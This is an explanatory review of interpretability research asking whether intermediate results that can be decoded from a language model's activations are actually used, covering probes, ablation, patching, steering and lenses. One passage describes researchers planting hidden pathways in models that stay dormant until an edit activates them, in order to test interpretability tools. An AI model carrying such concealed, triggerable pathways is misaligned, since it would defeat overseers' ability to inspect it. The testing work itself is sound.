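# Does making an intermediate step decodable make a language model use it?

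## What is the difference between holding an intermediate step and using it?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Many questions take more than one step to answer. Working out (7 − 2) × 3, for example, means subtracting to get 5 and then multiplying by 3. A model may answer "15" without writing out any steps, and researchers may still find the 5 among the numbers the network computed while producing the answer.

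Finding the 5 there does not show whether the model multiplied it by 3. An intermediate result can be decodable from a network's internal state even if the network computes the answer without using it. This matters to anyone trying to understand a model by reading its internal state, and to anyone hoping to improve a model by making its intermediate steps easier to read, since that only helps if later steps use them.

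### How a model gets from a question to an answer

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector at every token position and adds the result to that vector. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. They call its value at one position after one layer an activation. Millière (2024) explains in *Language Models as Models of Language* that nearly all current language models share this design, called the transformer, and that the most common variant learns by predicting the next word.

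Each layer has a block that processes each position separately and a set of attention heads that bring information from selected earlier tokens to the current position. Information moves between positions only through attention, and only from earlier tokens to later ones. After the last layer, an output layer converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

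Within a single pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. If a model solves (7 − 2) × 3 in two steps, some layer has to produce the 5 before a higher layer can multiply it, and a 5 that appears only near the top comes too late to be used. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) traced this order in questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". In LLaMA 2 7B, which has 32 layers, they could first read "John Lennon" at the word "Imagine" around layer 9 on average, and "Yoko Ono" at the end of the question around layer 16. When models got a question wrong despite answering each half correctly on its own, copying an activation from a later layer back into an earlier one produced the right answer in up to 66% of cases. That figure assumes the best choice of layers for each question, so it shows what was possible rather than a general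 way to fix these errors, but it fits the idea that the first step had finished too late.

But a model does not have to work in stages. It could calculate 15 as 7 × 3 − 2 × 3 without using the 5. It could also have memorized that "Imagine" and "spouse" go with Yoko Ono. Biran and colleagues tried to exclude such shortcuts by discarding any question that a model could still answer when either the song or the word "performer" was removed. Shortcuts are one reason why a readable intermediate step does not prove that the model used it.

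### Three kinds of problem

Most experiments use nested arithmetic, two-hop facts or state tracking. In nested arithmetic, such as (a ± b) × c, the intermediate step is the inner result or the inner operation. In a two-hop question, it is the bridge entity, the unstated item that links the two facts (John Lennon, in the example above).

State tracking means working out where a series of moves leads. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, use a robot on an eight-by-eight grid that can move, turn left or right, and put down or pick up markers. The training text shows the starting grid, the final grid and the program of six to ten actions that connects them. It omits the grids in between, which are the intermediate steps. The order of actions matters because turning before moving takes the robot to a different square than turning afterward. Researchers like such tasks because any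 intermediate state and next move together determine one correct next state.

### Tools for reading and changing activations

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one variable from a model's activations. They run the model on many prompts, record the activation at a chosen layer and position, label each activation with the variable's value (say, whether the inner operation is a plus or a minus), and test the trained classifier on prompts it has not seen. If it beats a sensible baseline, the variable is decodable at that layer and position. Millière urges caution about a high score because the model may hold the information without using it, or the probe may have learned the task itself from its labels.

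A low probe score also needs caution. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) warns that a probe can fail because of how researchers frame its target. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a model trained on records of Othello games. Probes for black versus white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" versus "your stone" reached 99%.

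The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own output layer to an activation from an intermediate layer and shows which tokens the model would rank highest if it stopped there. It misses information stored in a format the output layer doesn't decode. Biran and colleagues instead inserted the activation into a second prompt and had the model generate a description of it. This way, they found bridge entities in early layers where the output layer did not rank them among its top tokens.

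The other tools interfere with the model as it runs. Ablation removes a component, for instance by setting an attention head's output to zero, and measures how much worse the model performs. This shows whether the model depends on that component, though it can also push the network into a state it never enters normally. Patching, also called an interchange or a swap, replaces an activation with the one from another prompt and leaves everything else running normally. If the answer changes, the activation at that site affects it. A clamp is a narrower version that replaces only the part of the activation in a chosen subspace.

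Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations. One common method computes a function vector by averaging activations over prompts that demonstrate a task, then adds it to make the model perform that task. The direction used to read a concept may not be the direction that changes it. Lee and colleagues distinguish the claim that a linear probe can measure a concept from the claim that adding a vector can modify it. Mathematical results connect the two claims, but they cover only a model's last layer, and most steering is applied at earlier layers.

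### One example in full

Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a model's activations that separates prompts with an inner plus from prompts with an inner minus, and adds that direction while the model works on (7 − 2) × 3. Without the edit, the model answers 15. If the edit turns the subtraction into an addition, the inner result becomes 9 and the answer 27.

Now suppose the model outputs 27. The edit might have made the model add instead of subtract, or it might have left the subtraction alone and made the token "27" more likely at the end. Both would produce the same answer, so we can't tell from this prompt which happened.

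A second prompt can. The researcher keeps the edit exactly as it was and changes a part of the problem that comes after the inner step:

| Prompt | No edit | Edit changes minus to plus | Edit only pushes "27" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7 − 2) × 3 | 15 | 27 | 27 |
| (7 − 2) × 4 | 20 | 36 | 27 |
| (7 − 2) + 3 | 8 | 12 | 27 |

If the model executes the changed step, its answer moves to 36 when the 3 becomes a 4, because the multiplication uses the new inner result. If the edit only changes the output, the answer stays at 27. An edit with a cruder effect, such as raising every answer by 12, would give 27 with the 3 and 32 with the 4.

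The same approach can distinguish an edit that changes the operation from one that changes its result. For (8 − 2) × 3, an edit that turns minus into plus should give 30, since 8 + 2 is 10. An edit that overwrites the inner result with 9 should give 27, or 36 if the 3 in the problem is replaced with a 4.

The position of the edit also matters. An activation copied from the closing bracket of (7 + 2) × 3 contains nothing about the "× 3", because that part comes later in the prompt and attention covers only the tokens up to the current one. An activation copied from the end of the prompt may already contain the answer, 27, so patching it in could supply that answer with no multiplication left to do.

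### Grades of evidence

The evidence behind claims that a model "uses" a step varies widely in strength. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates four kinds of evidence, and work on steering adds a stricter fifth. The inner minus sign of (7 − 2) × 3 can illustrate all five.

The inner operation is *decodable* if a probe can identify it as a minus from an activation. This is weak evidence that the model uses the operation, because the minus sign is in the prompt and attention can copy it to later positions whether or not anything there depends on it.

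A component is *necessary* if removing it damages the answer. Quirke zeroes an attention head at every token position and compares the damage on one family of prompts with the damage on others, which helps distinguish heads that matter for that family from heads that matter for every prompt. Even if the damage is selective, the test doesn't show what information the head carries. It might be the minus sign, the 7, or only the fact that the problem is a sum.

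*Repairable in the same prompt* means that restoring the head's original activation undoes the damage. An experimenter can find out when the model needs the activation by restoring it only at the question's positions or only at the answer's. But this restores everything in the activation, so it doesn't show which information the model needs.

*Transferable to another prompt* is a much more demanding standard. The experimenter takes the activation from an addition prompt and puts it into a matched subtraction prompt, and the answer should move toward the one that addition would give. Quirke compares this with patches from prompts that share the computation or share the answer, since a patch may also carry over the wording and setting of its source. Quirke tested heads that were necessary, readable and repairable, and none of them cleanly transferred its operation to another prompt.

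Successful transfer would not show that the model carries out a changed step. The experimenter judges transfer by the answer, and an activation can change the answer in a new prompt by favoring certain outputs, as with the 27 in the worked example. A control that matches the answers will catch some of these cases, but an experiment cannot show that the later step used the edited one unless it varies what comes after the edited step.

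The 36 would earn the grade *acted on by a later operation according to its meaning*. A step is "used" in this sense when changing it changes later computation in the way its meaning predicts. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) propose this grade as the condition for saying that an edit has changed the state a model computes from, and they report a state-tracking model that meets it. In their version, the edited state stays fixed while the next move changes, just as the 3 becomes a 4 above.

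These grades are not strictly ordered. A model might compute from a step and still give the same answer when researchers remove the step at one site, because a second copy exists elsewhere. A model might also use a step in one kind of prompt in a form that does not carry over to another. A failed test is therefore stronger evidence against the site and edit that the researchers tried than against the claim that the model uses the step at all.

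### How the distinction arose

Researchers came to these distinctions through probes, which became popular in the late 2010s for testing what grammatical information language models represent. Probes scored very well, but researchers began to question what the scores meant.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe's high score reflects what the model represents or what the probe itself has learned. They worked with ELMo, an early language model, and with probes that label each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other parts of speech. They also built a control task in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. Grammar doesn't help predict random labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing words and memorizing their labels. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real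 task and 92.8% on the control task, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The two probes were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but their selectivity, which is Hewitt and Liang's term for the gap between the real and control scores, was 4.5 points for the probe with a hidden layer and 26 for the linear probe.

This check is still in use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predict whether patching in a state from a chain of written reasoning will succeed. Early states in the chain succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by recognizing a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes beat it. Control tasks like this can give much stronger evidence that information is decodable, but they can't show that the model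 uses it, because they test the probe and not the model's later layers.

A property can also be decodable when it doesn't help with the model's task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained one set only on sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the judgment. Probes read tense from these networks about as well as from networks trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. For one design, accuracy was 82.8% against 82.9%, where guessing would give 50%. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. Without them, accuracy fell to around 63%, still above chance and about the same for both kinds of training.

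Ravichander and colleagues then used an artificial task on strings of letters, where the right answer depended only on the first letter of each string. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still tell well above chance whether a string contained it. Smaller networks kept less of this irrelevant information. Networks with spare capacity seem to retain much of their input, which a probe can then detect.

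In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information from a model's activations instead of just reading it. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe did better than guessing. They then ran the rest of the model on the edited activations. They tested this on BERT, a Google model trained to fill in missing words. Removing fine-grained part-of-speech information from the last layer reduced BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 56.5%, so much of the damage came from losing the part-of-speech information.

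Phrase boundaries gave the opposite result. A probe could tell where a phrase starts with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer, but deleting that information changed word-prediction accuracy only from 94.0% to 94.2%. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation, across the six properties they tested, between how well a probe could detect a property and how much removing it hurt word prediction. Six properties are few for a correlation, so the phrase-boundary result is more convincing evidence that a model may not use what a probe can detect. That result covers only the last layer, though, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. In terms of the grades above, their method tests whether a property is necessary at one place in the model.

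In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) tested whether a network's internal parts behave like the steps of a stated algorithm. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first adds x and y, stores the sum at some location, and then adds z. To test this, the experimenter runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but replaces the activation at that location with the one from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the location holds the sum of the first two numbers and the network uses it, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3, or 12. Geiger and colleagues call this swap an interchange intervention. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the results of these swaps match the algorithm's for every pair of inputs and every intermediate value.

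The match has to hold for every value of z, so this test already includes the step from 27 to 36. Swapping in a 9 must give 12 when z is 3 and 16 when z is 7, and an edit that only pushes the model toward one output cannot produce both.

Geiger and colleagues also built a tiny network that holds a value it doesn't use. Given three numbers, it computes the sum of the first two, the sum of all three, and the third number alone. Its output depends only on the second of these values. For (1, 2, 3), the values are 3, 6 and 3, and the network returns 6. A probe can read the first value perfectly for every input. But if we replace that value with 9, the network still returns 6, while a network that added it to the third number would return 12.

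Geiger and colleagues found something similar in BERT, which they trained to judge logical relations between sentences with 88.5% accuracy. They looked for the relation between the two object phrases as an intermediate step. Probes could decode it at nearly every location they tried, even after subtracting the score on a control task. Swaps had the predicted effect at only a few locations, and even there only for some examples. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a later theoretical paper, extended interchange interventions to variables spread across many parts of a network.

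Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested the same contrast in arithmetic. They trained small transformers to convert a number N into another base B and report the digit at position D. In base 8, 100 is 144, so the digit at position 1 is 4. A textbook method divides N by B to the power D, rounds down to get a quotient, and takes the remainder when that quotient is divided by B. The networks answered 99.8% of unseen cases correctly, and linear probes could recover the quotient almost perfectly from the activations at the token for D. But much of the quotient was already readable there before training, when the weights were random, so the probe result alone doesn't show that the networks follow this method.

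Darade and Thorat then patched what the answer positions receive from the token for D, using donor prompts that differed in one input at a time. A quotient depends on all three inputs, N, B and D, so if the answer positions were getting the quotient from that token, a donor with a different N or B should have changed the answer. Instead, the networks gave their original answer every time. When the donor differed in D, they gave the donor's answer in 99.8% of cases. The answer positions were therefore getting the requested digit position from that token, not the quotient. The test covers only this route, and the networks combine N, B and D late, at the answer positions themselves, so some kind of quotient might still play a part there.

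## How can a probe or an intervention give the wrong answer?

In Darade and Thorat's networks, a probe recovered a quotient from a token, but the answer positions were not getting the quotient from that token. Probes can also miss information that is present. Interventions are usually stronger evidence, but they can produce the expected answer through a route the model never normally uses, or have no effect only because the edit was too weak.

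### A digit that probes miss

A digit copied from the question is the simplest thing to look for. If a word problem mentions 47 stickers, attention can copy the 7 to the last token of the prompt. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Aur Shalev Merin first looked for such a digit with an ordinary probe, which scored 40.8%. Always guessing the most common digit would have given the same score, so the digit seemed to be missing.

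To check, Shalev Merin made ten copies of each question that differed only in that digit, so any difference between their activations at the last token must come from the digit. Subtracting the average of the ten activations from each one removes what the copies share, such as the story and the other numbers, and leaves the digit's effect. A probe trained on these differences identified the digit in new questions 79–88% of the time on average in three models and 92–97% of the time in a fourth. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, and an ordinary probe, which uses one prompt at a time, was right only 12–27% of the time.

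More training data helped the ordinary probes, but they still scored below the ten-copy method. With 45,249 training questions, the best ordinary probe reached 31% in one model and 52% in another, while the ten-copy method scored 79% and 86% on the same test questions. The digit is hard to read because it changes the activation only slightly, while differences between questions cause many larger changes along the same directions. The ten-copy method removes that variation. Because it needs all ten versions, though, it can show that a digit is present but can't read it from a new prompt.

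A low probe score is therefore weak evidence that a value is absent. A high score is also ambiguous, because irrelevant parts of the prompt can be decoded as well. Shalev Merin added the sentence "Unrelated fact: a nearby park has 43 benches" to the questions and varied its last digit. In one model, the ten-copy method recovered that digit from the end of the prompt 96–100% of the time. Yet changing the digit altered the first token of the model's answer for at most 2.6% of questions. If the end of the prompt holds information about all the prompt's numbers, a probe that seems to find the sum of two of them may just be combining information about each.

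A probe can also pick up the word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, had models write out their reasoning on puzzles with several candidate answers. They trained two probes on the activation just before a model first named a wrong candidate. One predicted the name about to appear, and the other predicted the final answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next name scored 96.6%, against 23.4% for guessing, while the probe for the final answer scored 22.1%, against 18.6% for guessing. The final answer became readable, at 85.7%, one token before the model wrote it in its conclusion. Someone who probed only at that point could easily mistake the next word for a decision the model had already made.

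This pattern reversed on multiple-choice questions, where a different probe decoded Qwen3-8B's final answer much better than the next option the model would mention. The model, task and token positions also differed, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused the reversal.

### Was the value computed?

Shalev Merin proposes a series of tests for a value that a model would have to compute, such as the sum *a* + *b* in a word problem. Each test rules out a different explanation for a successful probe.

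The first compares the probe with the same kind of probe trained directly on the two input digits, *a* and *b*. If the activation holds separate records of the digits, a linear probe can add up evidence from the two but can't use interactions between them, so the probe trained on the digits should do at least as well. Shalev Merin calls that probe's accuracy the copy ceiling. If the probe on the activation scores higher, the model has combined the two digits in some way.

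Decoding the sum of two numbers with a probe doesn't show that the model added them, because a general mixture of the numbers can make many functions of them readable, including the sum. When one model was given plain additions such as "What is 247 plus 580?", a probe at the last token beat the copy ceiling by 37 percentage points for *a* + *b* and by 46 points for *a* − *b*, which the prompts hadn't asked for.

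Shalev Merin therefore uses pairs of problems that differ only in whether the first step is a plus or a minus. After removing the copied digits from the activations statistically, the test asks how much of the remaining variance each candidate explains. On plus problems, D₊ is the share explained by *a* + *b* minus the share explained by *a* − *b*. On minus problems, D₋ is the reverse. The final score is their average:

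I = (D₊ + D₋) / 2

If the activations favor differences by the same amount in every problem, D₊ falls as much as D₋ rises, and the score stays the same. To pass, a value must also have D₊ and D₋ both above zero, which means the activations favor the sum on plus problems and the difference on minus problems.

Even a general mixture of the inputs could score slightly above zero, so the test needs a threshold. Shalev Merin built 420 sets of artificial activations that contained copies and mixtures of the inputs but no special term for their sum or difference. In these sets, the score *I* was at most 0.19 times the share of variance explained by the value the problem needed. The threshold for real models is 0.30 times that share, and none of another 420 artificial sets reached it.

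The first version of this swap test, which compared probe accuracies instead of shares of variance, failed its positive control. Shalev Merin tried it on Qwen2.5-7B one token before the model wrote the result of a calculation. The model usually wrote the right result, so it must have had that result by then, but the test didn't detect it. Probes could read the sum, the difference and four random functions of the two digits there with 99–100% accuracy, so the probe for the right operation couldn't score meaningfully higher than the others. The version based on variance passed two new controls, in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, after Shalev Merin had set its rules.

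In small transformers trained for the purpose, the new version detected a value even at positions where nothing used it, so a positive result is evidence only that the value is present. It also gave a false positive in one of 270 further artificial sets.

To test whether the model uses the intermediate value, Shalev Merin sets the activations along the directions that encode it to what they are in another problem. The directions for a sum can overlap with those for the digits being added, so this edit could change the answer by changing the model's representation of an input digit. Shalev Merin therefore removes the overlap before making the swap.

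In Qwen2.5-7B, clamping one problem's result to that of a paired problem, one token before the model wrote it, made the model write the paired problem's result in 61% of pairs. Clamping a random subspace never did. These controls are easy to pass because the clamped value is the next word the model writes. The clamp also passed a harder control, a two-hop question about a city and an unstated country.

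### Do sub-answers exist before the model writes them?

This distinction matters for a published claim about chain of thought, the reasoning steps a model writes before its answer. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) asked whether models work out their answers before the chain begins. In one of their problems, "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", the sub-answer is B = 5 and the answer is A = 6.

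Kudo and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for every variable, token position and layer, and counted a value as computed once a probe exceeded 90% accuracy. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probes before the chain of thought reached 50.5% for the sub-answer and 17.9% for the answer, compared with 100% and 97.4% inside it. Eight other models showed the same pattern on this type of problem. Patching activations in the written chain often changed the final answer, while patching those in the problem statement had little effect. They concluded that models work out sub-answers and answers while writing the chain.

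But 50.5% is hard to interpret. The model might hold a sub-answer that the probe reads poorly, or the probe might be predicting the sub-answer from traces of the 2 and the 3. The 90% threshold can also miss values that are certainly present. When Shalev Merin ran the same kind of probe at the end of the prompt, it read one of the copied operands at only 59%, while the ten-copy method read the same operand there at 100%.

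Shalev Merin re-tested the claim in Qwen2.5-7B. Before the chain, the probes again found the sub-answer at 64%, well below the threshold. The model had combined the operands beyond the copy ceiling, but the swap test was inconclusive.

Interventions in a shortened chain, where the model writes only "b = 5, a = 6", were more informative. Replacing the whole activation at the end of *b*'s equation made the model write the other problem's *b* in 96% of pairs, and so did replacing only the directions for the copied digit. Replacing the directions for *b* itself, with the copied digit removed, did so in 2%. The model therefore takes mostly an input to the sum from that token. A clamp that left the copied digit in place changed the written *b* in 30% of pairs, which could have been mistaken for evidence of an early sub-answer.

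Shalev Merin then had the model answer without a chain. Five tokens separate the end of *b*'s equation from the token just before the answer. If the model works out *b* when it reads the equation and carries it forward through those tokens, replacing their activations should change the answer.

The choice of problems keeps the donor's answer from giving a false positive. Take these two:

- *a* = 1 + *b*, *b* = 3 + 1
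- *a* = 0 + *b*, *b* = 3 + 2

The two problems both have the answer 5, but *b* is 4 in the first and 5 in the second. Patching the second problem's *b* into the first should change the first problem's answer from 1 + 4 to 1 + 5, or 6. A patch that only copied the second problem's answer would give 5 instead.

Replacing the whole activation at all five tokens, at every layer, produced the predicted answer in 0.2–0.3% of pairs. Replacing the activations at the token of the operand that differed did so in 88–90%. The model therefore does not pass the sub-answer separately through the five tokens. It appears to read the operands directly and late, since replacing an operand's activation had almost no effect after layer 23 of 28.

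But because both problems have the same answer, this test can't detect a finished answer that the model is already carrying forward. Shalev Merin repeated it with pairs whose answers differed. This table shows how often the patch produced the answer it was expected to:

| Activations replaced, at every layer | Pairs with the same answer | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Token of the operand that differs | 88–90% | 99.8–99.9% |
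| Five tokens after *b*'s equation | 0.2–0.3% | 8.1–8.3% |

The 8% is clearly above zero but below the 10% threshold Shalev Merin had set in advance for a positive result. Most of it came from the equals sign just before the answer position, which on its own produced the expected answer in 5–6% of pairs. The equals sign might hold a weak version of the answer, or copies of the inputs that the model combines later. If the equals sign counts as part of the output, even this result fits Kudo and colleagues' conclusion.

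For direct answers, the patches support the claim that the model doesn't carry a separate sub-answer forward from the question. They don't show whether it ever forms one, since it could also look up the final answer from the three digits. When the model writes a full chain, it restates *b*'s equation before solving it, so it could have worked out a sub-answer earlier and ignored it. None of these tests shows whether it does, and the re-test covers only one model and single-digit arithmetic.

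### Edits that open a dormant pathway

The whole-activation patches above replace everything at a token, so they can't show which part of the activation matters. Researchers often search for a single direction that represents a variable. Distributed alignment search adjusts a direction until swapping the activation's value along it gives the answer the researchers want. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a direction can control the answer even if the model doesn't normally use it.

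They illustrate this with a network that copies its input, *x*, to its output. It has three hidden units, with the values *x*, 0 and *x*, and computes its output as

0 × (first unit) + 2 × (second unit) + 1 × (third unit).

The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third passes the input on to the output.

Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden values are (1, 0, 1), and we patch in the value from a run with input 5, whose hidden values are (5, 0, 5). We patch only along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The donor's first unit is 4 higher, so the patch adds half of that difference, 2, to each of the first two units. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third unit, which carries the input to the output, would give the same result,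 but we left that unit unchanged. The output changed because the patch used the difference in the first unit, which is disconnected from the output, to activate the second, which is normally dormant.

Language models have many directions that can contribute to this error. In GPT-2 Small, the block that processes each position expands its input to 3,072 numbers before compressing it to 768. At least 2,304 dimensions of the expanded activation therefore have no effect on the block's output, and a search can combine one of them with a dormant direction.

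Makelov and colleagues found an example in how GPT-2 Small completes sentences about two people. If Mary and John go to a store and the sentence ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model adds "Mary". They tried to switch its preference to "John" by patching information about the order of the two names. They measured the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, where anything above 100% would reverse the preference on average. Patching the whole expanded activation in one block slightly strengthened the preference for the right name (−8%), but patching a single direction within that activation reduced it by 46.7%. When they removed the part of that direction that had no effect on the block's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

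A direction in the residual stream passed the same check. It scored 140.7%, and 127.5% after Makelov and colleagues removed its disconnected part. They therefore don't reject subspace patching in general, but argue that researchers need evidence beyond a successful patch that the model normally uses the direction.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, disputed both the check and the evidence. They showed that the toy network's third unit also fails the check, although Makelov and colleagues regard that unit as genuine. Patching the unit from input 5 into input 1 gives an output of 5. If we first remove the part of its direction that cancels out in the output, the same patch gives only 1.8. A large drop therefore doesn't prove that a direction is illusory.

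Wu and colleagues also doubted the GPT-2 result. The suspicious direction changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, so they considered it a failure to find anything rather than a misleading success. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one answer, so a component that shifts the preference by nearly half can matter even if it doesn't change the answer by itself. Wu and colleagues' criticism of a second experiment, on recalling facts, seems stronger. That experiment fitted a direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, which shows little about how the model recalls facts in general.

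The reply weakens this check, but not the broader concern that a search can find a route the model doesn't use. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested that concern by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on all normal test prompts, so the models behaved as before, but an edit could switch them on. In a task of choosing "he" or "she", 81–100% of distributed alignment search's successes depended mainly on planted pathways when the pathways caused unusual activity in individual neurons.

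This shows that a search will use such a pathway if one is available, but not how common these pathways are in ordinary models. To check, Liu and Chen repeated each successful edit while keeping later neurons within the range they normally have when the model gives that answer. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes depended on activity outside that range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% in one task, but only for a search deliberately kept away from the directions the model was thought to use. The test is also much less reliable when every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual. So the problem looks rare in the smaller models, but it is harder to rule out in general.

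### Edits outside the model's normal range

A natural precaution is to check whether an edited activation still resembles an ordinary one, because many don't. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that several common kinds of intervention create activations unlike those the model normally produces (*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*).

Swapping part of one activation into another can produce an activation outside the normal range, even when both originals are normal. Suppose all normal activations lie within a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other can give (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the center. Grant and colleagues call such a change harmless if later layers ignore it and pernicious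 if it activates a hidden pathway. The same change can also be harmless for one claim and misleading for another.

Simple measures of an edit's distance from ordinary activations don't reliably show whether it succeeded through a planted pathway. In the "he" or "she" task, Liu and Chen found that edits that succeeded this way tended to be closer to ordinary activations than other successful edits. An edit can look normal where researchers make it and still cause abnormal activity later in the computation.

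Steering often moves activations much further from their normal range than a swap does. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes experiments on features, directions associated with particular concepts, in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Getting interesting behavior typically required setting a feature outside its observed range, usually up to ten times its maximum. One suspected reason is that related features normally change together, while the experiment changes only one. At around a hundred times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as the same token repeated indefinitely. Shih and colleagues scaled down function vectors and found that the vectors' effect can also depend on unnatural size.

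If an edit along a direction has an effect only when it is larger than a natural change, the experiment hasn't shown that the model relies on that direction in ordinary use. The edit can still be useful for controlling the model.

### Edits that supply the answer

An edit can also work because it supplies the answer itself, as with an activation taken from the end of (7 + 2) × 3. This was almost unavoidable in a test by Han and colleagues, who replaced the activation from just before the model named one candidate with the activation from just before it named another. The model then named the second candidate in 70% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position.

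Swapping the activation just before a name controlled which name the model wrote next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no edit. That activation has to contain whatever later layers need to write the name, so controlling the name is weak evidence of how the model reasons.

Clamping only part of an activation doesn't fully avoid the problem, because the directions for a sub-answer can overlap with those for the answer. In Shalev Merin's direct-answer problems, clamping the sub-answer's directions just before the answer made the model give the other problem's answer in 35% of pairs. Removing the overlap with the copied digits and the answer reduced this to 3%.

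### When no effect means nothing

The correction may have weakened the test too much for that 3% to show that the model doesn't use the sub-answer there. It left only 35–54% of the sub-answer's directions. In small models where Shalev Merin knew the value was used, this kind of clamp detected that use reliably only when at least 55% remained. A positive control has to match the real test in strength, because an edit that detects a strong signal may miss a weak one.

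Han and colleagues tried to steer Qwen3.5-4B toward a different candidate by moving along the direction that most increased their probe's score for it. Before drawing conclusions, they tested the edit at the point where the model writes its answer, and it changed none of 400 answers.

The same kind of edit changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases elsewhere in the text, so the software was working. But if steering can't change the answer even at a later step, its failure at an earlier step doesn't show that the model ignores the information there. The direction might be wrong, or the model might store the answer in a form that this edit can't change. Han and colleagues had decided beforehand that they couldn't interpret the experiment if it failed this check, and they drew no conclusion from it.

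An edit can also be too narrow. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a carry that a probe can read, such as the 1 carried in 7 + 5, controls written arithmetic. Steering along the probe's direction had no clear effect compared with steering along random directions by the same amount. But each edit changed only one token at one layer, so the model might still use a carry that it stores in several places.

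Averaging can also make an intervention with no effect appear to have one. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), steering along a direction associated with copying an earlier mistake seemed to raise the error rate from 5.3% to as much as 30.3%. The higher figure came from pooling three equal groups of examples, two with error rates of about 0% and one with a rate of about 94%, which average to roughly 31%. The pooled rate stayed near that level whatever the strength or direction of the steering.

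## Do ordinary language models use the intermediate steps that can be read from them?

Ordinary language models do use these steps in many cases, at least when a question combines facts. In the clearest experiments, researchers read an unstated step from a model and replace it with a different one, and the model gives the answer that follows from the replacement. But a model may hold the same step in several places and use only one of the copies, so the result depends on the task and on where researchers look.

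### A lens for words the model could say

The logit lens works poorly in early layers, which represent information differently from the last layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, 2026) corrects for this difference with a method called the Jacobian lens.

Suppose we change the activation at layer ℓ and position *t* by a tiny amount. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the last layer's activations, both at that position and at later ones. For tiny changes, a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian describes this shift. Gurnee and colleagues average the matrix over the starting position *t*, all positions *t*′ from *t* onward, and 1,000 prompts:

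J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

This gives one matrix per layer. To read an activation h, they multiply it by the matrix, rescale the result as the model normally would, and apply the output layer, W:

readout = softmax(W × norm(J(ℓ) × h))

The Jacobian for a single prompt mixes what an activation tends to make the model say in general with its effect in that prompt. Averaging over prompts isolates the general tendency, so when the readout ranks every token in the vocabulary, the top-ranked tokens are words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later, across many contexts.

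The lens also assigns each token a direction in the activations, which researchers can use for editing. To swap "spider" for "ant", they measure how much of each direction an activation contains, exchange the two amounts, and leave the rest alone. If the amounts are 4 for "spider" and 1 for "ant", they become 1 and 4. In symbols, V is a matrix with the two directions as its columns, V⁺ is its pseudoinverse, and σ exchanges two numbers:

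c = V⁺h

new h = h + V(σ(c) − c)

The pseudoinverse allows for any overlap between the two directions.

The lens can miss steps that are in the model. It has directions only for concepts that are single tokens, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that, under certain assumptions, the averaging favors signals that change slowly from token to token and filters out faster ones. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* adds that the lens finds the variables a model represents, but that we should expect to learn little about how the model computes them unless we edit them.

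### Changing the animal changes the number of legs

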